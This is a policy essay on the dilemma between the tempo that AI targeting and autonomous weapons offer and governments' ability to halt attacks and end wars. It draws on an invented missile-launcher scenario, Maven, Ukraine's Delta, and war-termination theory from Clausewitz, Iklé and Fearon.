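# Winning Fast or Staying Able to Stop: Decision-Makers' Dilemmas over AI in War

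## The choice between winning fast and being able to stop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, match weapons to them and, in some weapons, carry out the attack without a person at the controls. They want AI because it can increase tempo, the rate at which a force finds, chooses and attacks targets. The worry is that it may weaken the ability to halt, which is the power to stop attacks already ordered or begun while stopping them still matters. Governments and commanders often cannot have as much of both as they want, and they have to choose before the fighting shows which one they needed.

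### Six hundred launchers

This case and its numbers are invented. A government at war with a neighbour must destroy that neighbour's 600 mobile missile launchers. Its staff offers two plans. Under the automatic plan, software finds the launchers and assigns weapons, which attack without human approval. The force makes 200 strikes a day and finishes in three days. If the leader orders a halt, the last strike lands two hours later, because many weapons are already far away and some can no longer receive orders. Under the supervised plan, an officer looks at each launcher and approves each strike. The force makes 60 strikes a day, needs ten days, and can stop within ten minutes.

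We can calculate the lower half of the table if we also assume that the strikes run evenly round the clock and that each one destroys one launcher. A launcher-day is one launcher surviving for one day.

| | Automatic plan | Supervised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per day | 200 | 60 |
| Days to destroy all 600 | 3 | 10 |
| Time from halt order to last strike | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Strikes that land after the order | about 17 | one at most |
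| Launchers left after three days | 0 | 420 |
| Launcher-days before the end | 900 | 3,000 |

If every surviving launcher fires one missile a day, the supervised plan lets the enemy fire 2,100 more missiles. That difference favours the automatic plan, but whether it outweighs the 17 late strikes depends largely on what they hit. They may destroy launchers that the government wanted to destroy anyway. But the leader may have ordered the halt because the software had begun to mistake fuel lorries for launchers, or because the enemy had just accepted terms and its officers were driving out to hand the launchers over.

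The automatic plan also shortens the period in which a halt could be useful. If the enemy makes an offer at the end of the fifth day, 300 launchers remain to bargain over under the supervised plan and none under the automatic plan. The two hours and the ten minutes count only the time after the leader's order. The full halting delay runs from the start of a fault, or from a change of political aim, until the attacks stop, so it includes the time people take to notice that something is wrong.

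The leader must choose between the automatic plan, which would end the enemy's fire earlier, and the supervised plan, which keeps the power to stop quickly. The leader may need either advantage, but has to choose before anyone knows which.

### Why this is more than a trade-off

In an ordinary trade-off, decision-makers know what they are giving up. A quartermaster who buys fewer tents to buy more blankets knows what the army will lack, and can buy more tents next month.

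One could try to treat the launchers the same way. Let p be the chance that the war will call for a sudden halt, H the extra harm the automatic plan does if a halt is needed, and L the extra harm the supervised plan does if no halt is needed. The automatic plan does less harm on average when (1 − p)L > pH, or p < L/(L + H). If the two harms are equal, the leader should choose the automatic plan whenever a halt is less likely than not. The formula is sound, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The value of p depends on what the enemy will decide and on faults that nobody has found yet, and H could range from seventeen burnt-out trucks to a wider war. The leader also cannot switch to the other plan once the weapons have left.

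The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a conflict in which a person has a duty to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind fails the last condition, since protecting people plainly matters more than returning property. Jean-Paul Sartre's example is harder. A student wanted to fight the Germans, who had killed his brother in 1940, but he was his mother's one consolation. Some readers think the student was only uncertain about the consequences, which is not enough for a genuine dilemma, and that the duty to fight would have overridden the other if he had known he would make a difference in the war. Others hold that the two duties weigh the same whatever he knew.

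The leader with the two plans is in something like the student's position, with a duty to protect the population from the launchers and a duty not to let killing go on after it has lost its reason. Hindsight would probably show that one duty mattered more, which suggests the leader is uncertain rather than truly trapped. Philosophers who reject genuine dilemmas also have a short argument. If a person ought to do A and ought to do B, it seems that the person ought to do both, but "ought" implies "can", and the person cannot do both. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas has to give up one of those two principles. The launcher case is the same whoever wins this argument, because a leader who merely does not know the right answer still has to sign one plan or the other.

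### Weapons, advisers and software for a whole force

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This definition closely follows the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive classifies weapons by the role of the human operator, not by how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Quite old machines can therefore qualify. The Israeli Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, was arguably an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

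It is harder to establish how autonomous the newest weapons are. Russia has used a drone called the V2U since February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

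A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built for US forces by the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition models search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box round each possible target. Analysts check the labels. A user then picks a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

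During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is also far more than the 200 strikes a day in the invented automatic plan, even though Maven's design keeps a person choosing the target and ordering the strike. A force can therefore be very fast without formally removing people from the process. The rate averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone looked at any one target. Use of the system has spread quickly. It was in every US combatant command according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and by September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*,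 2026).

Other software coordinates a whole force at once. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in Donbas. It now merges feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' chatbot messages, and tracks drones in a force that flies around 400 types. Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use it, as Mukhina (2026) reported in November in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*. CSIS regards Maven as narrower than Delta because it was designed for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of unmanned craft in real time. But the Pentagon is now making Maven central to its effort to connect all its forces, so the system is expanding from giving advice to assigning targets across all of them.

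CSIS wants governments to count software that assigns targets to drones as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can select and attack targets without a person. Whatever its legal merits, the proposal seems right if the concern is being able to stop these weapons, because a fault in one drone may cause one bad strike, whereas a fault in the software can reach every drone in the force. The drones' shared link to the software could also help, because a single order might stop them all if they can still receive it.

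### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by where it sits relative to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can only stop one. If the person is out of the loop, the weapon needs no approval and nobody can stop it. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, credits a version of this scheme to Human Rights Watch. The supervised plan puts an officer in the loop. The automatic plan puts the leader on the loop, with a two-hour lag, and once a weapon has lost its radio link, nobody is in or on the loop for the rest of its flight.

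Whether a person is in the loop or on it often depends more on orders than on engineering. The arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security observes that a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles, can fire automatically if its crew sets it to, because waiting for a sailor's approval could lose the ship. Leys adds that a supervisor on the loop is of little use once the engagement moves faster than human reactions. A government that starts a war with people in the loop may therefore take them out of it partway through by changing a setting.

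Approving an attack is also different from being able to stop it, though the two are easy to confuse. The US definition of a semi-autonomous, or "in the loop", weapon covers fire-and-forget missiles, which need no further human input once a person has picked the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could carry on after losing the pilot's signal. The US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo can even switch targets. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) explain in *The Machine Beneath* that its crew sets limits on where it may search, but if it detects a different vessel within those limits, it will attack that one without anyone's approval.

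### Tactical and strategic decisions

Tactical decisions concern how to fight a particular engagement, such as whether the vehicle under those trees is a launcher and which drone should hit it. Strategic decisions concern whether to begin fighting, what result would be enough, and when to stop. An officer approving strikes under the supervised plan can call one off if the vehicle turns out to be a milk tanker, but doesn't know that the foreign minister took a call from the enemy capital an hour ago. The leader knows about the call but depends on lower-level commanders for information and military options, and Leys expects working with machines to affect those commanders most directly.

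Price and colleagues, three serving US officers, complained in 2018 that the debate focused on keeping people in the loop for battlefield weapons and mostly ignored software that advises on strategy. In their fictional scenario, the United States and China each field a system that may recommend action but may not authorise lethal force, and human leaders approve every attack. The two countries still fight a limited nuclear war within two hours of a collision at sea. The scenario illustrates how leaders can follow a rule about who approves each weapon and still lose control of the war as a whole, though it cannot show how likely such a war is.

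### Two questions that are not this one

Whether machines may lawfully kill is a separate question. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their concerns include compliance with two requirements of the law of war, distinction (telling soldiers from civilians) and proportionality (keeping harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain). The US government answers that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

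Suppose the lawyers clear every strike in the automatic plan because the launchers stand in open desert with no civilians for miles. The leader still has the same problem, since a strike on a lawful target can wreck a ceasefire if it lands an hour too late. Conversely, the supervised plan can be stopped in ten minutes, but it can still hit a hospital if an officer approves the strike by mistake. The questions of whether a strike is lawful and whether it can be stopped overlap in one respect, because supporters of a ban also cite the risk that the weapons will malfunction.

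Who is to blame for a machine's error is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one at a time and break the laws of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A court could hold the commander fully responsible, and fear of blame may well make commanders more careful beforehand, but neither would let anyone call back a swarm already in flight. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, has suggested fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" to record why they acted as they did, which has the same limitation. Leys sees some merit in the idea, but doubts that a report after the event is much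 use if the malfunction has already started a conflict.

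## What a victory costs and how wars are ended

Before signing one of the two plans, the leader needs some idea of what losses are worth accepting to get rid of the launchers, and of how the war will end once they are gone.

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that the value of the political object, which is whatever the government went to war to get, limits how much sacrifice is worth making for it and for how long. When the effort needed outweighs the object's value, the government should give it up and make peace. Governments at war find this hard to do. *There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (Bryen, 2019) reviews *Every War Must End* by Fred Iklé, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan. Iklé observed that people expect more from a settlement once they have made sacrifices for it, because they feel that the outcome should justify them. Their willingness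 to make further sacrifices therefore tends to grow with those they have already made.

### Where success turns into loss

Clausewitz's other idea comes from *Culminating Point of the Attack*, a short chapter of *On War*. He describes an attacker as trading troops now for advantages to use later in peace talks. The attacker's superiority usually shrinks as the army advances, because it has to garrison what it takes, guard longer supply lines and replace its losses. The attack was worthwhile if some superiority is left when peace comes. Most attacks reach a point where the remaining force can just hold what it has won. An attacker who goes past this culminating point invites a counterblow, usually heavier than the original attack.

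The culminating point of an attack is hard to identify, because it is often difficult to tell even which side is stronger. Clausewitz, in *Culminating Point of the Attack*, thought that everything may hang "on the silken thread of imagination". The attacker also has a reason to keep going, since the aim is to take territory and there is always more ahead.

A force of drones and missiles does not have to garrison territory, so it wears out in other ways. It may run short of munitions, or its strikes may bring the enemy's ally into the war. How far it overshoots the point where its strikes stop helping depends on its tempo and on the full halting delay, which includes the time taken to notice that this point has passed. Suppose that the strikes on the launchers stop doing any good at noon on the second day, and that the staff takes 24 hours to realise it. About 217 more strikes land under the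 automatic plan and about 60 under the supervised one. If the staff had realised at once, about 17 more would have landed under the automatic plan and at most one under the supervised one. Most of the overshoot in both cases comes from slow noticing, which a faster way of stopping the weapons would not fix.

### What the winner pays

The clearest effect of automation is to reduce the winner's own losses. Under the automatic plan, the government's people face fewer missiles, and fewer of its soldiers go near the launchers.

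Civilian deaths on the enemy's side are harder to compare. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong vehicle under either plan, 600 strikes will hit about a dozen wrong vehicles. But these mistakes often share a cause, such as a model of lorry that looks like a launcher from above, and people can remove the cause once they spot it. If spotting it takes a day, about one mistake will have happened by then under the supervised plan and about four under the automatic plan.

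The winner also has to deal with whatever remains of the enemy. The strikes may have killed the people who could sign a settlement, or the survivors may refuse to sign. Iklé noted that fighting increases hostility and makes each side fear that the other will attack again, so both grow more sceptical of compromise. France won militarily in Algeria, and in Iklé's view so did the United States in Vietnam, but both withdrew without a political victory.

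The remaining cost is escalation, which can swamp the rest.

### Seven days against a small chance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of war causes 10 units of losses. The automatic plan then leads to losses of 30 and the supervised plan to losses of 100, so the automatic plan saves 70. Suppose also that uncontrolled escalation would cause losses of 10,000. If the automatic plan makes escalation more likely by 0.7 percentage points, it adds 0.007 × 10,000 = 70 to the expected losses, which cancels the saving.

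A supporter of the automatic plan has a good reply. Any war can escalate on any day, and the automatic plan has seven fewer days. If the ordinary risk is 0.1% a day, ten days carry a risk of about 1.0% and three days about 0.3%. The shorter war avoids 0.7 points of risk, worth another 70 units, so the automatic plan can add about 1.4 points before it loses its advantage. Roughly,

break-even rise = days saved × (daily cost ÷ cost of escalation + daily risk of escalation).

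Here the break-even rise is 7 × (0.1% + 0.1%) = 1.4%. The two plans would still break even if the automatic war were more than five times as dangerous per day as the supervised one. The table shows the break-even rise, in percentage points, under different assumptions.

| Cost of escalation | No ordinary daily risk | 0.1% a day | 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 7.0 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 units | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
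| 100,000 units | 0.07 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

The right-hand column suggests that danger does not always call for the slower plan. When a war is already likely to escalate, ending it a week early avoids a great deal of risk. But automated weapons may also add the most risk in such a war, and the table does not show whether they do.

Experience can't settle the question either, because a government would have to observe about 210 such wars without a single escalation to be 95% confident that the automatic plan's total risk of escalation is below 1.4%. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with a powerful munition, believing that it has an 87% chance of success and unaware that it also has a 1% chance of escalating the war. Wallach offers this as an argument against such weapons, but in the launcher case an extra 1% risk over the whole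 war would make the automatic plan the worse choice in the first calculation and leave it ahead in the second. Wallach's 1%, however, is the risk from a single launch. If 600 strikes with independent risks are to stay within 1.4 points in total, each can have no more than about a one in 43,000 chance of causing escalation.

The seven days are also a guess. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites the historian Trevor Dupuy's finding that armies have hardly sped up since the early nineteenth century. Napoleon advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces managed about 10 in 1941. Enemies adapt, often more quickly and cheaply than the new technology was introduced. If enemy decoys stretch the automatic plan from three days to eight, it saves only two days, and the break-even rise drops to about 0.4 points. However, Dupuy's figures are for ground armies,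 and a campaign of air strikes can go faster now than in 1941.

### How wars end

A war ends only when both sides stop fighting, but the calculation assumes that it ends when the last launcher is destroyed. Military staffs have often planned the fighting in detail and merely hoped that the war would then end. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan's planners carefully counted equipment, fuel and men, while the service chiefs wrote that they might hope to "influence the trend of affairs" and so end the war. In the First World War, German planners worked out what Britain imported and in how many ships, then assumed that the British people would force their government to give in within five months. Bryen takes both cases from Iklé. Targeting software could make this habit worse, because a count of a thousand targets struck in a day is exact and looks like progress, even if the enemy's cabinet is no closer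 to ending the war.

Arms Control Wonk's essay *Every War Must End* (2013), named after Iklé's book, draws on Iklé to argue that leaders who choose war must have both a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending it. Iklé also opposed entering a war to punish the enemy by bombing targets whose loss would not defeat its forces. The launcher plans avoid that objection because launchers are part of the enemy's forces, but neither plan includes any diplomacy.

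In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why diplomacy fails even though war wastes things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two countries dispute a strip of land 100 kilometres long. Both know that country A would have a 70% chance of taking all of it in a war, and that the war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 kilometres. Fighting is then worth 60 kilometres to A and 20 to B, so both should prefer any border that gives A between 60 and 80 kilometres to fighting.

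Fearon found two convincing answers. First, each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. Second, a government may be unable to commit to a deal, because a country that expects to be stronger next year cannot credibly promise not to ask for more. Fearon thought a third answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, was weaker because governments can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

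A war that starts from ignorance may end as the two sides learn. Earlier theorists had mostly treated war as a single costly lottery, but Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, modelled it as a process in which the two sides keep negotiating while each risks military collapse. In the model in Slantchev (2003), *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, the two sides learn from both battles and negotiations. They learn more from the offers made and refused, even though governments can manipulate their offers but not the results of battles.

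How long the learning takes depends on what each side is hiding. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) models a government that makes offers to rebels, or to a rival state, and fights another round each time an offer is refused. When the rebels hide only how much the war costs them, and offers can follow each other quickly, the war ends almost at once, because the rebels know the government cannot resist improving an offer they refuse. When the rebels hide their military strength, the war can last for years. An offer good enough for strong rebels would also tempt weak ones, and if weak ones accept, the government learns that it offered more than it needed to and can go back to war, so the deal never holds. Both sides may fight for long periods without a serious offer, until the fighting has revealed enough for a sudden settlement.

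A government learns how strong rebels are partly from the battlefield. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong rebels always survive a month of fighting and weak ones have an 80% chance of doing so. A government that starts out thinking both kinds are equally likely should be 79% sure that the rebels are strong if they survive six months. If both kinds are equally likely to survive a month without either side winning, the government learns nothing about their strength from their survival.

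Commitment problems need a different solution. Reiter (2009), in *How Wars End*, argued that a government which does not trust its enemy to keep a settlement may refuse limited terms and fight for total victory. By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars from 1815 to 1992 ended with one state annexing the other or imposing a new regime on it. Slantchev, reviewing the book, asked how the other three quarters ended if total victory is the only sure solution. Reiter suggested that a government may settle for less if it loses hope of winning, foresees much heavier losses, seizes land that makes the enemy less dangerous, or finds a third country to guarantee the deal. Slantchev thought these plausible but could not see why any of them required fighting. Reiter's count matters for the launcher war because most wars ended with neither annexation nor an imposed regime, so there was usually an enemy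 government left that could accept terms.

That government may be unwilling or unable to do so. In a book Slantchev reviewed, Elizabeth Stanley listed three obstacles at home: leaders who benefit from the war, leaders who misread it, and leaders whom allies or domestic opponents trap in it. Iklé also noticed that peace may require a leader's removal, which the leader can hardly ask the cabinet to debate frankly.

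The Korean War shows that speed isn't the only thing that keeps leaders from ending a war. For its last 15 months the front was deadlocked, losses were very high and only the treatment of prisoners stood in the way of a ceasefire. The two sides finally signed essentially the same deal that had been on offer over a year before. Reiter thinks the Americans feared that returning so many prisoners would strengthen the Communist armies. Stanley blames Stalin for keeping China in the war until his death. Slantchev finds no evidence for Reiter's explanation and gaps in Stanley's. Whichever is right, these leaders had plenty of time to assess the war and kept fighting, so being able to stop doesn't help if a government doesn't want to.

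### Ending a war that machines are fighting

A war can end by agreement only if both sides learn something from the fighting, their leaders take it in, and each side can get its forces to stop when ordered. Automation could interfere with each of these.

A war between robots would show each side whose machines were better, but little about the other's resolve unless the machines were very expensive compared with what was at stake. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) contrasts this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and their citizens walk into booths to die when the computer counts them as casualties. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but very little about its real weapons.

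Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that software also makes strength harder to judge before a war. Anyone can count tanks, but it is very hard to know whose swarm has the better algorithm without fighting. People have always been hard to judge too. Scharre was among the many analysts who expected Russia to beat Ukraine within 30 days, because they could count Russia's equipment but couldn't measure the Ukrainians' will to fight. Machines might reduce uncertainty about the will to fight while adding uncertainty about software.

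Leaders also need time to understand what has happened. Suppose the enemy's generals need two days to get a reliable count of their surviving launchers, and its cabinet needs a third day to agree on an offer. By then the automatic plan has left nothing to bargain over. If the government wanted only to destroy the launchers, this doesn't matter, because it never needed the enemy's consent. If it was using the strikes to change the enemy's policy, it has carried out its whole threat before the enemy could give in. Slantchev's model makes this more worrying, because exchanging offers is the better way to learn and a three-day war leaves little time for it. However, losing 200 launchers in one day is a much clearer message than losing 60, and a frightened cabinet may meet sooner.

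Scharre worries about a larger version of the same problem, a war that runs at superhuman speed and nobody knows how to end. Stock markets have already had flash crashes, in which algorithms reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. Exchanges responded by adding circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too violently. Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout in war. An exchange can pause trading because it runs the market, but two opposing armies have no shared authority that could pause a war.

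In the wars Scharre describes, missiles and aircraft still take time to fly, so an exchange of missile salvos might last around ten hours, not milliseconds, and even a lightning ground invasion would take days. Scharre expects fighting to unfold in minutes only in cyberspace, and forecasts that large-scale fighting at that pace elsewhere is 30 or 40 years away. Ten hours is long enough for two leaders to speak on the telephone, but not for the reports, arguments and cabinet meetings through which governments have usually changed their minds.

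A leader who decides to stop fighting still has to get the order to the forces, a problem much older than automation. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on Christmas Eve 1814, and their armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic or either army had an order to stop. Modern forces have far better communications, which makes those communications good targets. Suppose the automatic plan begins by destroying the enemy's command posts and radio masts. On the third day the enemy's president accepts terms, but 40 launcher crews keep firing because the attacker has destroyed the equipment that would have told them to stop. The attacker's own weapons may also miss a halt order if they can lose their communication links. How to get a halt order through is a separate technical question.

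A late strike after a ceasefire does damage and also raises doubt about who ordered it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its enemy means to cheat, and that a cheat would certainly strike in the first two hours. If an honest enemy using the supervised plan has a 5% chance of a stray strike in that time, a strike should raise the suspicion of cheating from 20% to 83%. If an honest enemy using the automatic plan has a 90% chance of a late strike, one should raise the suspicion only to 22%. Late strikes therefore cause less alarm when they come from a force known for them, but this also makes deliberate cheating harder to detect. Negotiators can allow for a known two-hour delay by having both sides issue their halt orders two hours before the ceasefire begins, but they can't do this when nobody can estimate the delay.

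The ceasefire between Israel and Iran in June 2025 nearly broke down within hours. Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the ceasefire began and sent aircraft to retaliate, though Iran denied the accusation. President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, then spoke to Prime Minister Netanyahu. Israel then struck only a radar site near Tehran and called off the rest of the attack. The recall worked with crewed aircraft, functioning radios and a government that chose to comply. In Ukraine two months earlier, both sides reported hundreds of drone attacks during Russia's 30-hour Easter truce and cited them as proof of the other's bad faith. Scharre describes the drones in that war as mostly under remote control, so the dispute was mainly about what people had ordered. With autonomous drones, each side could also have blamed software for the attacks.

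### Whether cheap wars are longer wars

Automation should also change how much governments want to stop fighting. Gartzke argues that when machines replace soldiers, wars will become more frequent and less decisive. Leaders can begin them with less debate at home, because fewer families stand to lose anyone. The fighting is then weak evidence of resolve, since a government that risks only machines may not care much about the outcome. The loser can also refuse to concede, because it has lost only equipment, which it can replace, possibly with something better. In 1991, weeks of bombing did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. Gartzke concludes that if machines are too cheap to matter and the soldiers have left the battlefield, each side will be tempted to attack the other's civilians. Scharre also expects that people will have to suffer and die for wars to end.

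Fearon's border example shows why lower costs matter even between governments that reason well. If automation cuts A's cost of war from 10 kilometres to 2, fighting is now worth 68 to A, and the range of borders that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 60–80 to 68–80. A deal still exists, so the lower cost does not cause war by itself, but it leaves less room for misjudgement.

The claim about length is less secure. Gartzke admits that the Gulf wars and the Arab–Israeli wars were fast and fought with plenty of modern equipment, but replies that the disputes continued because the losers had not suffered enough to accept the result. That may be true, but it changes the claim from long wars to long disputes, and a dispute with little fighting is much less bad than a war. Fearon and Jin's model also points the other way. In it, hidden strength can keep a war going for long, but hidden resolve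 cannot if the two sides can exchange offers quickly, and robot battles would reveal strength. Both arguments could hold if machines fight too fast for anyone to make an offer, or if leaders cannot bring themselves to make one.

The war in Ukraine is a poor test of whether wars last longer when fewer people die in them, because it has been long and full of drones but has also killed a great many people. Scharre says that drones have helped to freeze the front, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. If drones have prolonged the war, they have done so by making attacks fail rather than by reducing the deaths in them. Gartzke and Scharre both recall the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun. Its inventor was horrified by the bloodshed of the American Civil War and hoped that faster-firing guns would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield.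 By the First World War, machine guns were killing soldiers in huge numbers.

An experiment provides direct evidence against part of Gartzke's argument. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) accepted that drones make it easier to start using force, but suspected that they also make it easier to avoid escalation. In seven games, 28 people with military experience formed small planning teams and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom were killed. All three teams in the crewed-aircraft scenario recommended military strikes, while none of the drone teams did. Seven games is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they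 would be the three crewed-aircraft teams was one in 35.

Real cases look similar. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said that having someone aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

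Lin-Greenberg's teams had lost an unarmed drone. Nobody asked them how they would respond to an attack by an armed one, which would matter more in the launcher war, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount. The finding is also compatible with Gartzke's view of how often clashes occur. If drones double the number of clashes and halve the chance that each one escalates, the expected number of escalations stays the same.

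A longer war is not always worse, either. A country that can defend itself without losing many people can hold out against an invader for longer, and most people would think that a good thing. Using the earlier figures, a 30-day war with losses of 2 units a day has total losses of 60, while a ten-day war at 10 units a day has losses of 100. But the longer war has 20 more days in which to escalate. If the risk of escalation is 0.1% a day, its expected losses are about 356 units, against about 200 for the shorter war. The longer war has lower expected losses only if fighting with machines cuts its daily risk by more than half, to below about 0.047%. Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that the risk could fall, though seven games are too few to estimate by how much.

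## The argument that speed wins

Gartzke expects machines to make wars drag on. Commanders who want the machines usually hope for the opposite, because the side that acts faster should win sooner. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The side with the higher tempo gains a military advantage.
2. Human approval is the slowest step in an attack.
3. Rivals will automate.
4. Losing a war costs more than the added risk of losing control of one's own weapons.
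5. Therefore a government should automate, which here means letting weapons attack without a person approving each strike.

A general belief in speed is not enough to support the conclusion. If a step other than the officer's is the slowest, a government can automate that step and leave the officer in place. If a rival would hold back in return, both governments might do better by showing restraint.

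### The faster side gains an advantage

John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps, known as the OODA loop. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients (works out what the observation means, using training and experience), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster has already turned again by the time the opponent responds to the previous turn. Boyd extended the idea to war in general in *Patterns of Conflict*, one of the briefings in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). He argued that speed should work because the faster side seems unpredictable and its opponents become confused when events no longer match their picture of them (slide reproduced in Slightly East of New, 2010).

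Mobile launchers illustrate why speed matters. If a crew drives its launcher out of a tunnel, fires after 20 minutes and is back under cover ten minutes later, an attacker who needs 40 minutes from sighting to impact hits an empty road. One who needs 25 minutes destroys the launcher after it has fired, and one who needs 15 destroys it before. Cutting the time from 15 minutes to five gains nothing against this crew. Because extra speed helps mainly when it gets the attacker under one of these time limits, a force has to know how its enemy behaves before it can judge how much a faster process would help.

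The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives the claim some support. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that after ten days Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its ballistic missile attacks by 90%, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* links the fall to strikes on launchers, stocks and factories. It says that strikes on leaders may also have disrupted Iran's chain of command, and that Iran may have been saving its missiles.

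Many of Boyd's readers think the popular version of the loop overemphasizes speed. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, points out that Boyd saw the real advantage in disrupting how the enemy understands the situation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that orientation matters most because it shapes what people notice and decide. Software can shorten the other steps without improving orientation. A force that misunderstands the situation will then act on its mistake sooner, and JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* warns that an emphasis on rapid action can make bad information more harmful. Critics cited by Johnson also doubt that the loop is much use outside air combat, for instance in a nuclear crisis or a civil war. Johnson answers that Boyd never meant it as a complete theory of how to win wars.

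Confusing an enemy government also makes it harder to negotiate an end to the war. On the first day of the war in Iran, US forces attacked command centres and military communications, as Defense One (2026) reported, and the opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many commanders. Nine months later, Americans were still asking who led Iran's negotiating team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), though the strikes may not be the reason.

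### Human approval is the slowest step

The argument for speed is clearest on warships. A radar on a 20-metre mast can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves at about 28 kilometres. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it flies at just under the speed of sound, or about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound. The Phalanx gun, which reaches about 1.5 kilometres, has between two and five seconds to hit it, which is too little time for anyone to weigh evidence.

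The ship gives up very little by leaving the gun on automatic. The targets are missiles with nobody aboard, the crew can switch the gun off, and its last shells land within seconds. A fault could still do harm before anyone reached the switch. Under the invented automatic plan, however, the last strike lands two hours after the order to stop. A navy's good reasons for letting Phalanx fire by itself therefore don't apply to weapons that fly for hours towards targets on land.

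Jamming in Ukraine gives militaries a different reason to take people out of the loop. A pilot flying a drone by radio needs to receive its video and send it commands. A jammer drowns out both signals, often in the last stretch before the target, and deciding faster doesn't help a pilot who has lost contact with the drone. If 30% of piloted drones get through, compared with 60% of drones that can finish the attack alone, a force needs about 333 of the first kind or 167 of the second to score 100 hits. An army short of drones and soldiers will find the second kind hard to refuse.

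However, there are other ways to beat a jammer. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the pilot in control but reduces range and payload. Jamming is also an awkward argument for anyone who wants to be able to halt a drone, because the noise that blocks a pilot's commands can also block an order to stop. This is a much bigger worry with a long-range drone than with a small one that has ten minutes of battery left, where the worry is limited.

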